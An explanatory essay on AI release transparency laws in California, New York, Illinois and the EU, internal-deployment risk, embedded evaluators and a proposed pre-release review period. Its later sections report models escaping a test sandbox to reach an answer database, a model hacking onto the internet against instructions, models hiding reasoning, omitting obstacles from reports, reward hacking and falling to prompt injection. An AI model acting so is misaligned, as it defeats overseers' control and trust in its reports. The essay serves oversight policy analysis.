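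Security is a good reason not to explain exactly how a company monitors its models or protects their weights. A thief could use such details, and so could a misaligned model, because published text may end up in the training data of later models. A developer can still say how well its monitoring worked. If a monitor caught 90 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage, publishing that number wouldn't reveal which ten got through or why.

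Competitive reasons for withholding information are harder to assess from outside. OpenAI reserves the right to protect its intellectual property, and the Seoul text allows companies to withhold sensitive commercial information. Withholding makes sense for training methods, which a rival could copy, but less so for test scores, since companies readily advertise the flattering ones. The company weighs the commercial harm of disclosure against the benefit to society, but it bears the harm while other people get most of the benefit, so even an honest company would be likely to withhold too much.

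Developers can partly address the problem of redactions by letting an outside reviewer read the full report and by publishing a list of what they removed, with the reason for each removal. Such a list would have helped with Anthropic's February risk report, from which the company removed an entire appendix, including its title.

Some of the competitive disadvantage comes from publishing alone. A company that publishes its results gives its rivals useful information and may get nothing in return. If every developer had to publish the same things at the same point, the exchange would be more even, and a company could no longer gain by withholding its results while others published theirs.

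## What does the law require before release?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a report by the day of release. New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union requires a more demanding document, but most of it goes to a regulator instead of the public. None of these laws requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

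### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to *frontier models*. A general-purpose model counts as one if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish a "transparency report". A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must include more:

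| Every frontier developer publishes | Large developers also summarise |
|---|---|
| Its website and a way to contact it | Their assessments of catastrophic risk |
| The model's release date | The results of those assessments |
| The languages and types of output it supports | How far outside evaluators took part |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | Other steps they took under their safety framework |

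A developer can put all this in a system card. Nothing in the left column concerns danger, so a company with revenue of $400 million could comply without mentioning any safety tests. The right column is an outline of a capability report, but it doesn't require developers to state token limits, numbers of attempts or results with safeguards off. A large developer that used no outside evaluators can say so. The law does not require a safety case, because a large developer doesn't have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

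SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, if a model contributes in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". Read literally, the third condition excludes an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step. Developers test for this danger, but the law may not require them to include it in their summaries.

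Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so promises that were voluntary now have some legal force. The drawback is that a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

A developer can redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full version for five years.

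### When does a model need a new report?

The developer must publish its report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an older one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

This definition addresses the "preview" problem that arose with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google opened a preview of a frontier model to the public today, it would need a report on the first day, whatever it called the release. Selling a model only to vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, also counts as deployment. GPT-5.6 went first to a small group of trusted partners. Whether that counts as deployment depends on whether they were mainly testing the model or using it for their own work.

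SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it sets its own rule for when it must report. This is reasonable for technology that changes quickly, but if two companies made the same change to a model, only one of them might have to tell the public.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's frontier model definition and transparency report requirement almost word for word. Large developers must describe their safety practices "in detail", which might make vague frameworks harder to defend. They must also file a disclosure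 statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It requires the same transparency report, except that large developers must provide the summaries in a machine-readable format. This would help outsiders compare models if developers used similar formats, which the law does not require.

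Law firms disagree about when Illinois will start requiring these reports, because the clause that requires them has no start date of its own. Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects most of the law to apply from January 2027 and the framework and audit duties to follow later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for transparency reporting. The disagreement has little practical effect, since California already requires the same information.

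The main new requirement in Illinois is that, from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither of the other states requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published to comply, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

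An auditor with this access, unlike an ordinary reader, could discover that a public summary left out an awkward result. But the audit tests whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company whose framework sets a threshold too high can still pass by applying it faithfully. An annual audit will also usually examine a model after its release. Anthropic put five models on sale between August and November 2026, so one audit could cover many release decisions.

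### The European Union

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing this risk. Developers of models in either group must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

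The Act leaves most of the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

The Model Report that signatories send to the AI Office describes the model, documents the risk assessment and safeguards, includes any reports from outside evaluators, and gives the reasons for releasing the model. It must also state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report is much closer to a safety case than anything in the American laws.

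The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. But the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim version immediately. People can therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator has the full report, even under the strictest of these regimes.

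The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports when this is needed to reduce risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but they don't have to for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A developer can be franker with a regulator than in a report its competitors can read, so the private report may well be better than a public one. But the public then depends on the AI Office to read the private report carefully.

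| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Main document | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report; annual audit from 2028 | Model Report, under the Code |
| Deadline | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment; audit report 30 days after the developer receives it | Market release, with up to 15 business days' grace |
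| Main reader | Public | Public | Public | AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One family under four laws

Suppose a large developer sells three tiers. The flagship has 200 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model has 20 billion active parameters. The developer trained it from scratch on 40 trillion tokens, of which the flagship generated 15 trillion. The third tier is a high-budget mode that runs many copies of the flagship in parallel.

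At 6 operations per parameter per token, training the small model took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating its synthetic data with the flagship took another 6 × 10²⁴, at about 2 operations per parameter per token. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training computation, which brings the small model's total to 1.08 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold. The American laws don't mention synthetic data, but the small model is far below their threshold even if that computation is included.

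| Tier | The three states | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Transparency report | Model Report |
| Small model | No report | Model Report, perhaps a shorter one |
| High-budget mode | New report only if it counts as "substantially modified" | Updated report if it materially changes what the model can do |

Whether the small model needs a report also depends on how the developer made it. When a developer modifies an existing model, the American laws count the compute from the original training run. If the developer had instead made the small model by removing some of the flagship's weights and retraining the rest, the flagship's 3 × 10²⁶ operations would probably count, and the small model would need a report. The laws could therefore require a report for one small model but not for another with identical abilities.

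Another weakness is that all three state laws count only the computation used in training. The developer could therefore describe the high-budget mode as the same model running for longer, and a court might well agree. The flagship's report would then have to cover the mode too, but none of the laws requires the developer to test the flagship at the larger budget.

These rules work well if danger increases with training computation, but badly for a small model with specialised hacking skills. Such a model could be more dangerous than the flagship at hacking and still need no report in any of the three states.

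A computation threshold is easy to apply because a developer can usually tell before training whether a model will exceed it, but must test the model to learn how well it can hack. The threshold also spares companies far behind the frontier. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need further legislation, and the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The number of models covered will grow even if the definitions don't change. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

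### Penalties and enforcement

The American penalties are small for the companies involved. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but this would have made little difference to a company of that size. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit by the state are probably stronger deterrents.

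Only large developers face civil penalties for failing to publish. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report, but none of the three acts sets a fine for failing to do so. Few smaller companies can afford to train one, so this gap affects few developers for now.

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Proving that a report is missing would be easy, but proving that a two-paragraph summary of a weak test is inadequate would be much harder, because the laws set no standard for the tests. The ban on materially false or misleading statements might help, but it exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time.

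The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. For a company selling a dangerous product, withdrawing it could cost more than the fine. It is unclear whether California or the Commission had penalised any developer under these rules by December 2026. New York and Illinois could not have, because their laws were not yet in force.

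### How OpenAI turns the law into procedure

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses one set of procedures for California and the EU. It serves as both the safety framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI also treats California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report as one kind of document.

Before OpenAI releases a covered model, it runs automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities related to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A score above a preset level indicates that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff then consider other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards before it deploys the model. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI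 considers its methods there exploratory and relies more on monitoring after release.

Two parts of this procedure go beyond what the American laws specify. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better software may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

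Under SB 53, OpenAI's framework should explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, but the framework gives no clear test. OpenAI says it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. For the EU, it lists further training, new uses that materially increase risk, and serious incidents as possible reasons to update a report. A larger inference budget is not among the examples, so the framework doesn't make clear how OpenAI would treat a new high-budget mode.

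OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU Code. The framework doesn't name the New York or Illinois laws, but it says that it covers "various" laws and that OpenAI will update it as requirements change.

### The government's 30-day review

In 2026 the US government asked developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. None of these laws provides time for such an assessment. The White House talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks, but Semafor reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the details. Outsiders therefore don't know what a model has to do to pass, or what happens if it fails.

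Thirty days is a tight but workable schedule. It contains about 21 business days, and under the EU Code at least 20 are appropriate for most kinds of evaluation. That would leave little time to fix a serious problem and test the model again.

People familiar with the plan told Politico that the review would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost software. This would let the government concentrate its few qualified testers on the strongest models. But price is a poor guide to danger, because a cheaper tier can soon match a flagship that the government would have wanted to review, as GPT-6.2 Sol did with GPT-6 Astra on general benchmarks. A better exemption would depend on a short test of each tier's dangerous capabilities, run on a budget an attacker could afford.

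The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A developer that knows the exact tasks can train its model to do well or badly on them. A hostile government could also use results on offensive hacking to learn which methods work. The Semafor columnist adds that early knowledge of these capabilities may be strategically valuable to the United States, giving it a reason to keep that knowledge private.

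Critics respond that nobody accepts secret standards for medicines or car safety. If the criteria are secret, the public can't judge whether a pass means anything, and independent researchers can't point out a weak test. A company also can't tell whether the government is holding its competitor to the same standard, which matters when a review could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

The columnist thinks the critics are wrong, because the science is so immature that there is little to hide yet. He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe over decades through regulation and scientific progress. This comparison is a weak defence of secrecy, since aviation became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes. Outside criticism is also especially useful if the criteria are still rough.

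The government could publish the criteria and keep the tasks secret, as examiners do. It could say which dangers it tests for, how large a budget it gives the model, what result would cause concern and how many models have reached it, without helping an attacker much.

The White House also chose a voluntary approach to company oversight. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company could ignore this public commitment without breaking the law.

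The Accord's auditor resembles the one Illinois requires. A company that skips the Illinois audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own law only if that standard requires independent audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

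## Can evidence published before release change the decision?

A report published on release day satisfies California's law, but by then the developer has already decided to release the model. A reader who finds a weak test in it that day can still influence a lot, but not whether the model goes on sale.

| When the evidence appears | What an outsider can still influence |
|---|---|
| Before release | Whether the model goes on sale, who gets it first, and with which safeguards |
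| On release day | Whether customers adopt it, how quickly the developer fixes problems, and the next release |
| Later | Withdrawal, lawsuits, new laws and later models |

An objection raised before release helps only if the decision is still open. A company that has announced a date and promised the model to customers will find it hard to stop the release two days beforehand. The objector also needs enough detail to make a specific objection, and somebody with power over the release has to be willing to listen.

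### Five releases in 2026

| Model | Use inside the company | Public evidence | Access outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least six weeks before the announcement | Full system card, April | Selected organisations; never on general sale |
| Claude Fable 5 | Some time before 9 June | System card at release | General from 9 June; suspended, then restored on 1 July |
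| GPT-5.6 | Some time before 26 June | Preview system card with the limited release | Trusted partners from 26 June; general from 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release, at first under restrictions | Warning on 7 August; threshold announced on 1 September; system card on 3 September | Rollout from 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tested, then held back | OpenAI's explanation in late September | None |

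Anthropic came closest to the full practice with Mythos Preview. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that it published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a significant leap in cyber capabilities. Anthropic had already decided, based on its own tests, to withhold the model from general sale, so publishing the results didn't cause that decision. But publication gave outsiders about two months to think about such models before Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public.

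With Fable 5, the decision changed after release. Somebody found a jailbreak, the model went off sale, and it returned 22 days after its launch. At launch, Anthropic had already disclosed the UK AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had published that two weeks earlier and given the Institute time to continue, the testers might have found a serious weakness before customers had the model. (They might also have found a different one.)

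The US government changed the GPT-5.6 release by asking OpenAI to start with a small group of partners. This left 13 days between the preview and general release, during which anyone could read the preview card. It's unclear whether any reader's objection affected what OpenAI did on 9 July.

The public learned 27 days before GPT-6 Astra's release that the model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and two days before release that it was. The system card was not available before release. OpenAI's own assessment determined which safeguards the model needed. But in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already committed to safeguards during the development of any Critical model, regardless of its release plans. Outsiders could at least hold the company to that commitment, which it made before it had this model to sell.

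OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of weaknesses it had found itself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company on problems with the model "staying within scope and authorization" and with how it reported its work to the user. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November, and OpenAI published the system card the same day.

That card contains a result an outsider might have wanted to discuss before release. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This resembles one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, and it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. A reader with two weeks to review the card could have asked OpenAI how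 bad the problem had been in GPT-6.1 and what level it considered acceptable.

Private tests decided three of these cases, a government request shaped one, and a discovery after launch changed the other. There is no clear sign that a public document changed any of them. Publication can still be useful in a way that a list of dates wouldn't show, because a developer that knows it will have to publish a bad result has a reason to fix the problem first. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to do better work when they expected an audit.

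### Why release can be too late

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents on consecutive days, neither involving a product the public could use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes both. In one, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, along with a more capable unreleased model, escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers.

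In the other case, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model and later redeployed it internally with better safeguards. The company did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the incident. In the meantime, it celebrated the model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning the problem.

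A system card for the finished product would have done little to prevent either incident. The preview card for GPT-5.6 was already public when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the versions involved lacked the product's guardrails. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the attack to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

There are also dangers that outsiders wouldn't notice. Developers increasingly use their models to write the code that trains the next ones, and OpenAI said the share of its computing power spent on writing internal AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months. A misaligned model could sabotage that work long before the developer considered selling it. An employee could also misuse a model that has no guardrails, or a thief could steal it.

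Mythos Preview shows how early the important decision can come. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before making it widely available to staff. Staff then had it for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If the model had been badly misaligned, the 24-hour check would have mattered far more than anything Anthropic published in April.

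Holding a model back doesn't remove this risk. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* covers an Axios report in which staff at both companies described unreleased models that concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations in tests. The sources are anonymous, so their claims are hard to assess, but Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

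OpenAI's safety-case guidelines for training show that it has moved some of its checks earlier. With GPT-6.2 Astra, its first released model at the High level for AI self-improvement, it also strengthened internal monitoring. The protection belongs there because a model that speeds up AI research is mainly a concern inside the company that built it.

### What developers could disclose about internal models

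California already requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state a summary, usually every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. According to Transformer, an earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies opposed that provision and legislators dropped it. One AI science adviser in the governor's emergency office reviews the summaries, and the law sets no minimum for what they must contain.

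The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the attack on Hugging Face seemingly wouldn't be reportable under the California, New York or Illinois law, according to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer.

Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Their proposal includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as training or evaluating other models, even if the public can use it too. This is sensible because releasing a model to the public doesn't reduce the danger it poses to a training pipeline.

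The full list includes scores on tests of AI research skill, how long models work without human direction, who has access, and what share of the company's internal inference runs on internal models. Because all this would be a lot to ask at once, they pick four disclosures to start with:

| Priority disclosure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond | Whether it followed its own plan after an incident |
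| How internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models | A leap like the one in Mythos Preview |
| Which safety measures apply to internal models | Whether staff use versions with fewer protections |
| What share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how | How easily a model could tamper with its successor |

Maheshwari and colleagues ask for something closer to a safety case. Whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a risk report arguing that the deployment is safe. One report would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice, and it could usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. Information about threats from insiders would go mainly to regulators.

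A report's trigger matters as much as its contents. Suppose a company reports only every 90 days and uses a new model internally for 42 days before announcing it. If the model is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle, the chance that no report falls within those 42 days is (90 − 42) / 90, or 53%. Charnock and colleagues avoid this by asking for a report every 90 days or after a significant change, whichever comes first, though someone then has to decide which changes are significant. They mention a proposal to update the report whenever something invalidates the existing safety case, which would be a good rule for a company that has a safety case.

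Describing safeguards in detail is a security risk, and disclosure could also intensify competition. A company that learns a rival has shifted much of its computation to internal research may do the same. Charnock and colleagues' answer to most of these concerns is to publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They also distinguish between methods of shaping a model's behaviour, which are mostly safe to describe, and the specific safeguards that catch violations, which often aren't.

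A company might look less closely at its own practices if it has to publish what it finds. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a report is true. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because others could later use a written record against them. That seems too optimistic for reports that stay private, because the record restrains a company only if someone competent reads it and can compare it with other evidence.

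### Testers who get in before release

Outside testers can supply some of that evidence. METR received versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.2 to test. The table of contents of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card lists sections on external evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The developer can learn such results before it decides, while everyone else reads them when the card comes out.

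Testers often receive the model only shortly before release, which limits what they can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, and an evaluator who has only the model can't find out whether monitoring covers every place where staff use it.

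Evaluators with access to the company itself can uncover such problems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across companies. These exercises don't depend on a launch date, so a company can fix what evaluators find without postponing a product.

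### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing *embedded evaluators* into AI companies, meaning outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. The two companies have since done rather different things.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and the company can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of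 model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom, though. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval.

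OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of evaluators but considers the terms well short of Altman's pledge. The published terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments, with redactions in narrow categories |
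| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal computations during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

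METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and software rewards its successes.)

The restriction on Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is the most serious for anyone hoping to learn about models before release. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work with at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The assessment could therefore influence OpenAI's decision about an unreleased model without the public learning what it found. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

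Apollo Research has a different difficulty, because it can't publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which is useful because readers will at least know where the gaps are. But the confirmation requirement still gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that an embedded evaluator is best placed to find.

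Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

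Narrow access can still produce useful results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a programme in which six evaluators will spend four months on four questions, including whether training rewards subversion and whether models have attempted it during internal use. The questions are specific enough that the evidence could contradict OpenAI's answers. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the day after it announced the programme, and Transluce doesn't start until December, so the reports will come too late to affect that release.

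Evaluators' influence on later releases is uncertain. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Transluce can raise disagreements about its access with OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but the terms it lists do not include the power to delay a release.

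### How independent can an invited guest be?

An evaluator that a company invites in also has to worry about being invited back. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* gives a clear example, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident. The two groups stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that the risk of deterring companies from calling in outsiders had shaped their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting the report.

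The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. With less time, they might have reached a different or weaker conclusion without knowing what was missing.

Reuters also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. The companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, which is reasonable given how much access evaluators have. One proposal is to bar evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. But the technical details a company regards as secret may also be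 the evidence for an evaluator's conclusion. The METR report on research acceleration lost much of its strongest public evidence this way.

Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do excellent work, but these ties would make a favourable report from it less persuasive than a critical one.

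### Gray Swan's tests after release

A tester needs a developer's permission much less when the models are already on sale. The start-up Gray Swan publishes its results in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 indicators. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, one of these is *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

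Another indicator measures *indirect prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Attacks compromised one Nvidia model 94.3% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3%. That is the best result on this indicator, while a different Google model has one of the worst results on the first. A customer who judged Google's whole range by either number would be misled.

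These comparisons are valuable because Gray Swan applies the same tests to every company's models, whereas each developer chooses the tests in its own system card. Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, but it developed 12 new tests with Nvidia. That could be a conflict of interest, although Nvidia's poor result doesn't suggest favouritism.

The low score for GPT-6.2 Astra calls for some caution, because OpenAI found more signs that this model recognises tests than it did with GPT-6 Astra. Twenty-five scenarios also can't represent everything people ask an agent to do. Still, the differences are large enough to influence which model a company buys, and a developer that expects Gray Swan to test its next model has a reason to look for the same flaws first.

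### The case for a review period

A fixed review period would require the developer to publish its capability report and safety case some days before general release. How long it should be depends on how quickly outsiders find serious problems. If they have the same chance of finding a given flaw each day, and would need *T* days on average, the chance that they find it within *t* days is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

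Suppose testers with access to the model need 10 days on average, while people who can only read the documents need 100. (Both figures are invented.) The last column compares the delay with the 75 days between the launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Review period | Flaw found, with access | Flaw found, documents only | Share of 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 7% | 9% |
| 14 days | 75% | 13% | 19% |
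| 30 days | 95% | 26% | 40% |

In this example, a week with access is more useful than a month with documents alone. During a review period, the developer should therefore publish the documents and also give independent testers access to the model with its real safeguards. The testers might find problems like the jailbreak that took Fable 5 off sale. People who read the documents are better at noticing other problems, such as a test with a low token limit or a claim that doesn't follow from the evidence.

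Waiting delays customers' access to a better model, and in cybersecurity some of them would have used it to fix vulnerabilities. The developer could give such customers early access, as it already does in limited releases. Two weeks is also a large part of a flagship model's commercial life at the current pace, and a company that waited alone would lose that time to its rivals. A voluntary review period is therefore unlikely to last long among companies competing this closely. If every developer had to wait, each would lose two weeks and their order would stay much the same.

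Leaks are a weaker objection to publishing early. Rivals do learn from a report what is coming, but OpenAI accepted this when it previewed GPT-5.6 and warned about Astra. Giving more testers access raises the risk of leaks somewhat, which is a reason to choose a small number carefully.

A more serious problem is that a review period delays the public but not the company's own staff. During those two weeks, the developer could keep using the model to build its successor and extend its lead over everybody else. A longer review makes this worse. The remedy is to require the argument for internal use first, as Maheshwari and colleagues propose, and then use the pre-release review for whatever has changed, such as new users and different safeguards.

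A public review of fourteen days would be a sensible starting point for new flagships and for any tier that crosses a higher capability threshold. It needn't delay models that the US government is already examining for 30 days, because it could run during the second half of that period. A smaller tier that passes a proper comparison with a reviewed model could go on sale immediately.

The developer should also have to answer specific objections in writing before it releases the model. Otherwise, it could just wait for the fortnight to end. It might need to make changes during that time. OpenAI, for example, adjusted how readily the GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. A good review would lead to more such fixes, so the rules would have to allow them without restarting the fortnight each time. The developer could publish a list of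 changes with new test results, and restart the fortnight only if a change made the model more capable or removed a safeguard.
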